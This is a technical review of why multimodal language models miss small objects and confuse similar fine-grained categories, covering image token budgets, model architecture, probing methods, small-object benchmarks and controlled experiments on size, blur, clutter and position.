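# Missed small objects and confused similar categories in multimodal language models

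## How these models read an image, and the two errors

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Much of the literature calls it a "multimodal large language model". A user sends a photograph, screenshot or scan with a question, and the model answers in words. Claude, Gemini and the GPT models work this way, as do open models such as Qwen and LLaVA.

Two errors recur in these models' answers. In the first, a missed small object, the model leaves out or misreads something that a person could make out by enlarging the original image. For example, a street photograph shows a distant speed-limit sign that reads 20, and the model answers 30 or says there is no sign. In the second, a confused category, the model finds the object but gives it the name of another kind that resembles it. For example, a Laysan albatross fills most of the frame, and the model calls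 it a black-footed albatross, a different species of the same genus. Researchers call categories as narrow as a species of albatross or a model of aircraft "fine-grained".

### The token budget and token span

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of words, and images as visual tokens, each of which represents a small square of the picture. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, puts the square at 28 by 28 pixels for Claude, and OpenAI gives 32 by 32 for its recent models. Each model has a token budget, the maximum number of visual tokens it accepts for one image, and most services shrink larger pictures to fit. Claude models from version 4.7 on have a budget of 4,784 tokens and a limit of 2,576 pixels on the long side; older ones have limits of 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the token limit determines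 the final size of nearly all photographs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shrinks images to 2,500 tokens at its "high" setting, while its default setting keeps them at full size and rejects any above 30,000 tokens. Google's *Media resolution* lists budgets from 280 to 2,240 tokens for Gemini, with 1,120 as the default.

For a small object, what matters is how much of that budget falls on it. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure this as

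S = m × s ÷ t

where m is the object's side in native pixels (the pixels of the original image), s is the number of pixels the model receives for each native pixel, and t is the side of one token. For an oblong object, m is the square root of width times height. The result S is the object's token span: how many visual tokens it covers along one side. Anyone who knows the size of the image and the service's rules can work it out before sending the question.

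Suppose a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels contains a square sign 60 pixels across. Shrinking the photo from twelve megapixels to one divides each side by √12, or about 3.46. The photo becomes 1,155 by 866 pixels and the sign about 17 pixels across, so with 28-pixel tokens the sign's span is 17 ÷ 28, or about 0.6. Lettering a quarter as tall as the sign would then be about 4 pixels high, near the limit of what current models can read. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven current models on printed codes in an image too small to need shrinking. The models needed capitals roughly 4 to 6 pixels tall to read half the codes.

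Older Claude models keep slightly more than one megapixel. Vohra and Xu also calculated how several services process a photo of exactly this size, and the last column below shows the formula's result for the 60-pixel sign.

| Service and setting, 2026 | What the model receives | Token side | Span of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, before version 4.7 | 1,270 × 952 pixels | 28 pixels | 0.7 |
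| Claude, 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 pixels | 28 pixels | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 pixels | 32 pixels | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000 × 3,000 pixels | 32 pixels | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash, default | 38 × 28 tokens | not published | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4,000 × 3,008 pixels | 32 pixels | 1.9 |

The Gemini figure looks worse than it is. Vohra and Xu estimate from their reading tests that a Gemini token on a large photo covers a patch 60 to 70 pixels wide, so it carries more detail than a Claude token. It is therefore safest to compare spans within one model. When a service shrinks images to a fixed budget, an object of the same pixel size also has a smaller span in a larger photo. The same 60-pixel sign has half the span in a photo of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels that it has in one of 4,000 by 3,000.

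### From patches to a written answer

After being shrunk, the image passes through three components. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this design for the models of that time, and *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as standard.

1. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features.
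2. A connector converts these lists into the form in which the language model represents words. Some connectors convert them one by one; others condense them into a smaller, fixed number.
3. The language model takes the converted visual tokens together with the words of the question and writes the answer.

Some models have no separate encoder. Fuyu-8B, an open model from 2023, feeds the pixels of each patch straight to the language model.

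Either error can arise at several of these steps. Shrinking comes first, and no later step can restore the detail it removes. To recover that detail, the user has to go back to the original image. The user can resend it at a setting with a larger token budget, if the service offers one, or zoom by cropping the region from the original and sending it with more visual tokens. Cutting the image into patches adds another difficulty, because a patch border can run through an object. If the 17-pixel sign lies at a random place on a grid of 28-pixel squares, the chance that it fits inside one square is (1 − 17/28) in each direction, or only about 15% overall. Otherwise its pixels are spread over two or four patches, each mostly background.

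Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspect that captions mostly describe the main things in a picture, which tend to be large, so encoders and language models get little training on small ones. In the albatross example, the encoder may give two species nearly the same features. The connector can then lose detail when it condenses the features. Yu and colleagues report that training it to match image features to text can also blur fine-grained categories when the text is less specific than the categories.

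The language model then has to find the sign among about 1,300 visual tokens (42 × 31 for the one-megapixel photo). This task grows with the call load, which is how much one request must search through and report. For the bird, the model has to connect the features to the right name, which may have been rare in its training data. The model's expectations can also override what the image shows. *InCue* (2026), which presents a method for drawing a model's attention to the target while it answers, shows failures with both early and late causes. When the target was extremely small, mostly at a budget of 576 tokens, the visual tokens had already lost the detail, and directing attention to the right place barely changed the answer. In other cases, the model relied on typical colors, such as red for a fire hydrant or white for a tablecloth, even though the image showed otherwise.

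So the same wrong answer can come from different steps, and its wording does not always show which one. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right once they added tiles cut from the original. In about half of these cases, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.8 Flash had chosen the option saying that the image did not show enough detail. The two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 48% and 43% of all these cases, compared with 9% and 5% for the two Claude models.

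Shrinking the photo can matter even for the albatross, which is large in the frame. A bird 1,000 pixels long still spans ten tokens in the one-megapixel version, but its 100-pixel bill spans only one, and similar species often differ in just such a part. *QuIC* (2026) tested image classifiers that have no language model on American crows and common ravens, which are both black all over. In the examples shown, the classifier that mixed up the fewest birds concentrated on the throat and beak, while the weaker ones took in the general black shape or the background. A model can therefore confuse two species because it detects the bird but misses a small part such as the bill, which is a smaller-scale version of missing a small object.

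### CLIP and the linear probe

Researchers locate the failing step by testing parts of the chain separately. The vision encoder in many of these models is CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. CLIP can therefore classify images without a language model. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is done. Each category name is put into the phrase "a photo of a …", and CLIP picks the category whose phrase has the list of numbers most similar to the image's, measured by cosine similarity. Since the LLaVA models contain CLIP, they should in principle name categories as well as CLIP does alone. If they do worse, the problem arises after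 the encoder.

A linear probe can run a similar test at any point in the chain. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, records its internal features for a set of labelled images, and trains a simple classifier that uses only a weighted sum of those features. Testing the classifier on new images shows whether the features separate the categories. Zhang, Unell and colleagues took features from the last layer of the language model, while Yu and colleagues took them from the visual side. If a probe separates the two albatrosses but the written answer does not, the information needed to tell them apart reached that layer and the model failed to turn it into a name.

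The comparison somewhat favours the probe over the written answer, because the probe learns from labelled pictures of every category before its test. A low probe score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because it shows only that the probe found no simple weighted sum. The information may still be there in a more complex form.

### Ways of asking for a category

Visual question answering means asking a model a text question about an image and scoring the reply. Questions about small objects are usually about a colour, a position or some lettering, though Shi and colleagues ask for the coordinates of every instance of a symbol. There are three main ways to ask about categories, and Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used all three in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, testing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

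With a free answer, the model can write any name. This is closest to everyday use, and blind guessing almost never succeeds. Scoring is difficult because someone must decide whether "albatross" is a correct answer for a Laysan albatross. Zhang, Unell and colleagues accepted a reply only if it contained the category's exact name. Kisel and colleagues used a text encoder to match each reply to the nearest name on the list, which puts chance accuracy at roughly one in a thousand.

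When the question includes the full list of 1,000 names, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Many open models from 2024 could not process a prompt that long. Newer models can, but they sometimes answer with a name that is not on the list. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of images and the open model LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%.

Multiple-choice questions usually have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a yes-or-no question. *African or European Swallow?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) uses multiple choice because it avoids ambiguous replies. The difficulty depends almost entirely on the wrong options. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) on the same 625 photographs with different sets of options. Scored against ImageNet's original labels, it got 99.6% right when the three wrong options were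 random, 90.7% when they were look-alikes, and 74.7% when it was given the full list of categories.

Scores from the different formats can be compared after correcting for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among n options for the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/n. The table shows k for each format at a score of 62%.

| Format | Chance level | Share known at a score of 62% |
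|---|---|---|
| Free answer | close to 0 | about 62% |
| Full list of 1,000 names | 0.1% | 62% |
| Four options | 25% | 49% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 24% |

In practice, models seldom guess evenly among the options. A model that can rule out two of the four will be right half the time by guessing between the other two.

### Close in looks, close in meaning

A wrong option can be hard to tell from the right one because the two categories look alike in pictures, or because they are close in meaning, as when they are near each other in a classification or in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues choose wrong options that are close in meaning, such as other species of the same genus for a bird. Kisel and colleagues choose options that look similar, based on a record of which categories a separate image classifier tends to mix up. Geigle and colleagues use CLIP to select the names that it has trouble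 distinguishing from the right one.

Many confused pairs are close in both looks and meaning. *Fine-grained Discriminative Localization via Saliency-guided Faster R-CNN* (2017) examined the errors of an image classifier on 200 kinds of birds. The most confused pairs, such as Brandt's cormorant and the pelagic cormorant, looked almost the same and belonged to the same genus. The two albatrosses in Yu and colleagues' example are closer in meaning than in looks. An adult Laysan albatross has a white head and belly, while a black-footed albatross is dark brown nearly all over. Categories can also be closer in looks than in meaning. Kisel and colleagues show a photograph that GPT-4o labelled "scuba diver", although the correct labels are T-shirt, sunglasses and bubble.

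This distinction helps diagnose why a model confuses two categories. If it confuses two birds with plainly different plumage, a weak link between features and names is a likely cause. If it confuses a crow with a raven, the features themselves may be too similar.

### Errors outside the two definitions

A model that describes a dog in an empty street has invented an object, which is a different error from overlooking one. Answering "albatross" for a Laysan albatross is too coarse but correct. A model can also read an image correctly and reason badly from it. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), a model was asked what is prohibited in a street scene. It correctly answered "speeding" from the whole photo. When it also received an enlarged view of the signs, which read "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!", it answered "slow down", which is an instruction to drivers rather than a prohibited act.

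Wrongly calling a fire hydrant red because hydrants are usually red is a borderline case. The answer misreports something in the picture, so this report counts it as a misreading if the hydrant is small, even when the language model caused the error and the colour was preserved when the image was shrunk.

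## Benchmark scores on questions about small objects

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Most small-object benchmarks ask multiple-choice questions about photographs, but the size of the objects differs widely between benchmarks.

### The tests and their targets

V*, which Penghao Wu and Saining Xie published in late 2023, has 191 questions about high-resolution photographs. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), 115 of them ask about an attribute of a small object, such as its colour, and 76 ask about the relative position of two objects. HR-Bench has one version with 4K images and another with 8K images. *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search* (2026) reports that the 8K version has 200 questions, half about a single object and half about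 relations between objects. Researchers ask the model each HR-Bench question four times, with the options in a different order each time, so a model that always picks the first option scores only 25%.

ZoomBench has 845 questions, each with a marked region that contains the evidence. The questions in TextVQA are about text in everyday photographs. That text ranges from tiny to large enough to fill the frame, so the total score is a poor measure of how well a model reads small text.

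In TreeBench, a test on crowded photographs, the target covers about 3% of the image on average, according to *ViRA* (2026). WaldoBench asks models to locate Waldo, the figure in a striped shirt from the children's puzzle books, who usually covers at most 0.1% of the picture. In an image of 1,568 visual tokens, the limit for older Claude models, an average TreeBench target would cover about 47 tokens and Waldo usually at most 1.6.

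SOUBench, a 2026 test, limits objects to an area of 1,024 native pixels, equal to a 32-pixel square. An object of that maximum size fills 0.16% of the benchmark's 800-by-800 images but only 0.008% of its largest image, which measures 4,731 by 2,789 pixels.

### Scores since 2023

The table's scores for the older models and Gemma come from *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and those for the other 2026 models come from *ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A dash means that neither paper gives the score.

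| Model | Year | Zoom tool | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, published with V* | 2023 | yes | 75.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | no | 66.0 | 59.0 | 55.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2025 | no | 87.9 | 73.9 | 70.4 | – |
| DeepEyes-7B | 2025 | yes | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | no | 87.4 | 90.0 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | no | 89.0 | 88.6 | 84.0 | 61.0 |
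| Qwen3.8-max | 2026 | no | 92.2 | 91.1 | 81.8 | 67.1 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 2026 | no | 76.6 | 70.5 | 67.2 | – |
| Gemma-4-4B, steered to zoom | 2026 | yes | 92.0 | 82.1 | 79.4 | – |
| ZoomLynx-4B, best version on V* | 2026 | yes | 94.8 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 62.6 |

Without any zoom tool, the best score on HR-Bench 4K rose from 59% for GPT-4o to 91% for Qwen3.8-max. Models have little room left to improve on V*. V* also has only 191 questions, so chance alone can move a score near 90% by about four points either way. GPT-5.5 got 167 questions right and Qwen3.8-max 176, which is too close to rank them with confidence. ZoomBench still separates models, since even the best of these models miss about a third of its questions.

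Papers sometimes report different scores for the same model, which adds to the uncertainty. For PixelReasoner-7B, a model that zooms in on images, Wang and colleagues list 80.6% on V*, while Wei and colleagues list 84.3%.

A zoom tool does not always help, and its effect depends on its design. Wei and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-VL-4B without tools, with their own zoom tool, and with the cropping tool that comes with the model. The scores were 41.1%, 47.1% and 53.4% respectively on ZoomBench, and 80.6%, 80.1% and 71.7% on V*. The cropping tool therefore gave the highest score on ZoomBench but the lowest on V*. Scale Labs found that the effect of image tools also differed between models. In its benchmark, removing the tools lowered GPT-5's score by 11 to 14% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7%.

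Two broader vision tests give some indication of how newer models perform, though neither concentrates on small objects. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces the September 2026 leaderboard of PerceptionBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% on locating things, 62.4% on counting and 62.1% on attributes. Claude Fable 5 scored 70.4%, 52.9% and 60.9%. The leaderboard page of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* also covers a test of visual perception and graphical reasoning, on which Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 45.0%. The 26-point gap between the two GPT models suggests that the GPT-5.5 scores above may already understate what OpenAI's current models can do.

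### Finding Waldo

WaldoBench remained hard for the leading models of mid-2026. An answer counts as correct if the model's point lies within 5% of Waldo's true position, and a random guess would be correct about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues took the scores of other models from the benchmark's leaderboard and added their own.

| Model | Zoom tool | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | yes | 37.7% |
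| GPT-5.5 | yes | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | no | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | no | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B, steered to zoom | yes | 53.0% |

The test has only 53 pictures. The top three scores in the table correspond to 20, 19 and 14 finds, so Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by one picture.

Wang and colleagues say that models without zoom failed because shrinking the image lost detail, and that models with zoom often got stuck among look-alikes. The example they print supports the second explanation more than the first, at least for recent Claude models. The image measures 2,048 by 834 pixels, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepts it at full size. A Waldo covering 0.1% of it would be about 41 pixels across and span one and a half tokens. That is small, but many times taller than capital letters that current models can read. The harder part is checking a beach or fairground full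 of tiny figures, many of them in stripes.

### SOUBench

*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOUBench, a set of 18,204 questions on 3,034 driving, aerial and underwater images from five existing labelled collections. A program used the labels to write six questions per image, each with one right option and three random wrong ones, and four students checked the output. The team tested 15 models, mostly from 2025, and the paper doesn't mention giving them a zoom tool. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast ran with reasoning switched off.

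GPT-5.2 had the highest score of any model, 58.97%, followed by the open model InternVL3.5-14B with 58.65%. People scored 82.50%. Correcting for guesses among four options lowers the scores to about 45% for GPT-5.2 and 77% for people. The human figures are consistent with a sample of only 360 questions, six on each of 60 images. If so, a single answer changes the human score on one task by four to seven percentage points.

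The table gives results by task for driving and aerial images. VLM-R1, a model with three billion parameters, had the best average on driving scenes.

| Task | People, driving | GPT-5.2, driving | InternVL3.5-14B, driving | VLM-R1, driving | People, aerial | InternVL3.5-14B, aerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the kinds of small object | 76.2 | 44.8 | 54.6 | 42.1 | 68.0 | 56.3 |
| Count all small objects | 76.2 | 61.9 | 72.4 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 41.7 |
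| Name a given object | 90.5 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 70.0 | 88.0 | 69.8 |
| Locate the object in a marked area | 100 | 46.1 | 25.0 | 89.7 | 100 | 61.9 |
| Count one kind of object | 81.0 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 72.2 | 84.0 | 57.0 |
| Name the object in a given position, such as topmost | 85.7 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 88.0 | 64.6 |
| Average | 84.9 | 61.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 58.6 |

GPT-5.2 averaged 56.9% on aerial images, where it got only 35.9% of the questions on counting all small objects right.

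On questions about locating objects in driving scenes, VLM-R1 scored 89.7%, while the much larger InternVL3.5-14B scored exactly at chance. Different coordinate systems are a more likely reason for this gap than differences in visual ability. SOUBench takes its boxes from labels in pixels. VLM-R1 was developed from Qwen2.5-VL, which also gives positions in pixels, but InternVL uses a scale from 0 to 1,000, so some models probably misread the options. Consistent with this, InternVL3.5-14B scored 72.2% on aerial images of 800 by 800 pixels, where the two scales nearly agree.

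For counting questions, the instructions define a small object as one of at most 1,024 pixels, so whoever answers must leave out the larger cars and fish in the same picture. This limit is hard to judge by eye, and people correctly answered only 42.9% of the underwater questions on counting all small objects, compared with 60.1% for GPT-5.2. Random wrong options also help a model that can only estimate, since a rough guess is enough if the true count is 12 and the other options are 3, 40 and 95.

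Across all underwater images, people scored 78.6%, Qwen3-VL-8B 63.7%, GPT-5.2 59.4% and InternVL3.5-14B 57.5%. These results should be considered separately because Han and colleagues found no underwater collection with small objects, so they shrank ordinary photographs until the animals were small enough. Zooming in cannot recover the detail lost in shrinking.

All three aerial collections use the same size limit, but the best model scored 71.9% on AI-TOD and only 52.0% on VisDrone. Han and colleagues attribute the gap to VisDrone's cluttered streets and partly hidden objects. Human scores also fell, from 93.8% on AI-TOD to 61.7% on VisDrone.

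Larger models did somewhat better. Within the InternVL3.5 series, going from one billion to 14 billion parameters added four to seven points, depending on the type of scene. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on similar questions added less than two points.

### Small and regular objects compared

SOUBench has no matching questions on larger objects, so its scores do not show how much of the difficulty comes from size. *Understanding Visual Detail Hallucinations of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared small and regular objects using yes-or-no questions about COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The researchers wrote 3,000 questions on whether an object is present, 100 on its colour and 400 on the relative position of two objects. They used one set of images with small objects, again of less than 1,024 pixels in area, and an equal number of images chosen without that filter. They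 tested 11 models, none with a zoom tool, and all did worse on small objects. Each cell below gives the accuracy for small objects, then for regular ones.

| Model | Present? | Colour | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1 / 89.2 | 63.0 / 85.0 | 60.0 / 61.8 |
| Eagle-X5-13B | 81.0 / 89.5 | 70.0 / 82.0 | 63.5 / 73.0 |
| CogVLM2-19B | 65.7 / 90.1 | 64.0 / 85.0 | 61.8 / 67.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 67.3 / 88.7 | 65.0 / 80.0 | 60.0 / 67.5 |

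Guessing gives 50%, so GPT-4o was weak on position questions regardless of object size. There were only 100 colour questions, so each colour score could be off by about ten points. The result on presence is reliable, and the true gap may be wider because the unfiltered set also contains some small objects. Of these four models, CogVLM2 scored highest on regular objects and lowest on small ones, so a good general score does not guarantee a good score on small objects.

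Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model favours yes or no. Qwen-VL-Max reported only 36.5% of the small objects that were present, and almost never reported one that was absent. The researchers then asked it to locate the object before judging its colour. It could not find the object in over 40% of its replies, and in 95% of those cases its earlier, direct answer had been "no". Many apparent colour errors therefore came from failing to find the object.

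Qwen2-VL accepts images of any size, and doubling the photographs' width and height raised its accuracy on small objects from 72.3% to 75.1% on questions about presence and from 64.5% to 70.0% on questions about position. Enlargement adds no detail, so the gain must come from how the model processes the same detail when it covers more visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every image to one fixed size, did not improve.

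The study also bears on Zhang, Hu and colleagues' proposal that models are trained on too few small objects. The researchers extracted the objects named in LLaVA-1.5's training texts, used a detector to measure them in the images, and found that small ones were common. This is evidence against the proposal for LLaVA-1.5's own training, but the researchers did not examine the earlier training of its CLIP encoder.

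### What else an average contains

The type of question can affect scores more than image size does. On HR-Bench 4K, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 89.8% on questions about one object and 58.0% on questions about relations between several. Its single-object score was only five points lower with 8K images. A model would therefore score lower on a benchmark with more relational questions, even if its ability to see small objects were the same.

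*LENS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with eight kinds of question about one collection of 3,400 photographs, which contain objects of all sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.6% on whether an object was present, 62.0% on reading text in a given region and 60.2% on counting. The open model DeepSeek-VL2 scored slightly higher on counting (61.4%) but much lower on presence (77.7%), so which of the two scores higher overall depends partly on the mix of questions.

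Models also count less accurately as scenes fill up. On UNICBench, a counting benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.5% on the easy images and 15.8% on the hard ones. The hard images have both more objects and denser crowds, so the drop could be due to either or both.

When a target is too blurred for anyone to identify, the best reply is that the picture does not show it, but most multiple-choice tests don't offer that option. Wei and colleagues included 74 questions about such targets in their benchmark, after checking by hand that enlarging the image would not make them answerable. Qwen3-VL-4B, with a zoom tool, declined to answer 52 and invented answers to 21. An ordinary benchmark would count both kinds of reply as errors, unless an invented answer happened to be right.

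A model can also answer correctly without seeing the target, by luck or by assuming what is typical. *ViRA* addresses this with 762 sets of questions on photographs of 24 to 108 megapixels. Each set contains the original photograph and two edited versions with different answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all three. A model that calls every fire hydrant red would fail a set in which an edited hydrant is blue. The edits do not vary the object's size, however, so this test also does not measure the effect of size.

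## Controlled experiments on size, image quality, clutter and position

Small objects in photographs usually differ from large ones in more than size. Zhang, Hu and colleagues sorted TextVQA questions into five equal groups by how much of the image the relevant text covered. Accuracy rose with the size of the text, and the gap between groups reached 22 percentage points for BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, and 9 points for GPT-4V. But the photographs with the smallest text also contained, on average, about twice as many other pieces of text as those with the largest (14.9 against 7.6). The small text was also blurrier. BLIP-2 receives every image at 224 by 224 pixels, and at that size the text in the smallest group covers only 26 to 80 pixels in total.

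Size, clutter and blur could each explain the gap, and a benchmark average cannot separate their effects. A controlled experiment changes one factor and holds the others fixed, so a change in accuracy is probably due to that factor.

### Digits on a white background

Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore made their own images. They printed random numbers in Arial on a white background and asked five open models to read them. The journal version of their paper, *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (2026), calls text reading a "surrogate task" for general visual perception. Reading requires a model to recognize shapes and how they are arranged, and the correct answer is less open to dispute than an object's type or colour. The score gives partial credit for a nearly correct number.

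Two manipulations separate the effects of size and image quality. Shrinking a 300-pixel image of a digit to 50 pixels and enlarging it back to 300 removes most of the digit's detail but leaves its size unchanged. Cutting out the middle 100 pixels of an image and enlarging them to 300 makes the digit three times as large without adding detail. The table gives the results of the first version, from 2024.

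| Factor | What varied | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Font size of the original drawing, from 2 to 20 | Final size, position | Steep rise from 4 to 8, then level, for all five models |
| Size | Enlargement of a size-8 number, from 1 to 5.5 times | Quality, position | Most models improved; Qwen-VL-Chat did well at every size, and LLaVA-1.5 changed little |
| Look-alikes | Number of other numbers in the image, from 0 to 9 | Target's size, quality and position | Scores fell; Qwen-VL-Chat lost 10 points at font size 8 and none at 12 |
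| Position | Place of the number in the image | Size, quality | Qwen-VL-Chat's best and worst places differed by 58 points |

Poor image quality hurt every model. Accuracy levelled off at font size 8 for all five, whether the number had three, five or seven digits, and the researchers themselves found smaller text hard to read. If the font size is in pixels, as is usual in image software, digits of size 8 are just under 6 pixels tall. That is close to the 4 to 6 pixels Vohra and Xu measured for current models, so this limit seems to depend more on the image than on the model.

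Enlarging a number helped most models read it even without added detail, and it helped more when the number had more digits. Qwen-VL-Chat did well without the enlargement. Its training included 25 million text-reading examples, with synthetic text in 41 English and 11 Chinese fonts.

In the test with look-alikes, the target appeared as "a = 665" and the others as "b = …", "c = …" and so on, so the model had to find the right label before reading the number. The look-alikes reduced accuracy most for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Fuyu-8B, and relatively little for LLaVA-1.5. Fuyu-8B had read isolated numbers better than LLaVA-1.5, so a model's accuracy on isolated numbers did not predict how much accuracy it would lose to clutter.

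The 58-point gap is between the best and worst of 256 positions, and Qwen-VL-Chat was nearly perfect in most of them. Most of the other models did worse on the right side of the image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspect that text in training images mostly lies near the centre and runs from left to right.

They also moved numbers gradually across the borders between patches. Four of the five models read a number better when a vertical border ran through it than when it lay inside one patch. A number on a border covers two patches, so more visual tokens represent it. Horizontal borders, which cut through every digit at once, helped only LLaVA-1.5. The journal version stresses that shifting an object by a few pixels can cause a drastic decline in performance.

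### Printed codes and current models

Vohra and Xu test models from 2026 in a similar way, using printed codes on plain grey canvases of four sizes. A thick red ring surrounds each five-character code, so the model has to read the code but hardly has to search for it. The table shows how tall capital letters had to be, in native pixels, for a model to read half the codes. The columns give the long side of the canvas.

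| Model and setting | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, "high" | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

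Most of the rise in required letter height on large canvases comes from shrinking the image. Comparing Claude's two size limits tests this directly, because the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side on the two largest canvases. If shrinking were the only cause, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. The measured ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the 8,000-pixel canvas, but only about 1.55 for both models on the 4,096-pixel canvas.

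Shrinking the image cannot explain all of the results for Qwen3.8-27B. The model receives the three smaller canvases at full size, yet the capital-letter size it needed rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the canvas grew. The larger canvases also produced many more visual tokens.

### Clutter and position in pictures

Clutter matters more when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, as when looking for Waldo among other striped figures. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) adapted a test from the psychology of human vision in which a person looks for one item among many. When the target differed from everything else in a single feature, such as colour or size, advanced models found it about equally well however many other items there were. When only a combination of features identified it, they reached a limit as the number of items grew.

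Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested clutter in real photographs. They painted everything irrelevant to the question white in high-resolution images from V*, leaving the relevant region at its original size and place. Every model they tested did better on the painted versions. The white area also reveals where the target is, so the gain may come from easier searching as well as from fewer look-alikes.

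Studies agree that position matters but disagree on which positions are best, so moving an object to the centre may not help. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, moved arrows around an image and asked for their direction, with eight possible answers. Llama-3.2-11B was right 35.9% of the time in the outer areas and 27.2% in the middle, and Qwen2-VL 44.1% and 39.4%. Schild and de Melo placed whole pictures on a larger white canvas and found the opposite pattern in LLaVA-1.5, which kept 67% of its correct answers when the picture was in the centre and 59% when it was in the top left corner. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figures were 87.0% and 86.4%, so the effect almost disappeared.

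### Enlarging the whole image without new detail

Schild and de Melo's main experiment used 1,000 questions from five general benchmarks, including charts and mathematical diagrams. They enlarged each image to between 1.5 and 6 times its original width and height by interpolation, which calculates new pixels from neighbouring ones. This adds no new information and leaves each object's share of the image unchanged, so a model that responded only to the content would give the same answer at every size.

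The ten models often changed their answers. For six of them, the table shows how many correct answers stayed correct and how many wrong answers became correct.

| Model | Original accuracy | Correct answers kept | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.2% | 75.1% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.9% | 77.7% | 47.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.9% | 89.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4% | 87.1% | 34.9% |
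| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.0% | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 68.3% | 39.8% |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest original accuracy but lost the largest share of its correct answers, so higher accuracy did not guarantee stability. Several models improved at 1.5 times the original size and declined at larger sizes, while others declined from the first enlargement. Enlargement can help by spreading an object over more tokens, as it did for Qwen2-VL in the COCO study, but it can also produce a kind of image that the model handles less well.

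Schild and de Melo conclude that only a small fraction of errors reflects a basic inability to reason about the image. The correction rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A model that guesses again on a yes-or-no question will correct half of its errors by luck. Llama-3.2-11B's correction rate, averaged over all the manipulations, also drops from 47.7% by the researchers' own measure to 16.6% by another measure in the same paper. The published formulas do not explain this difference, but the higher figure may count an error as corrected if any one of the enlargements fixed it.

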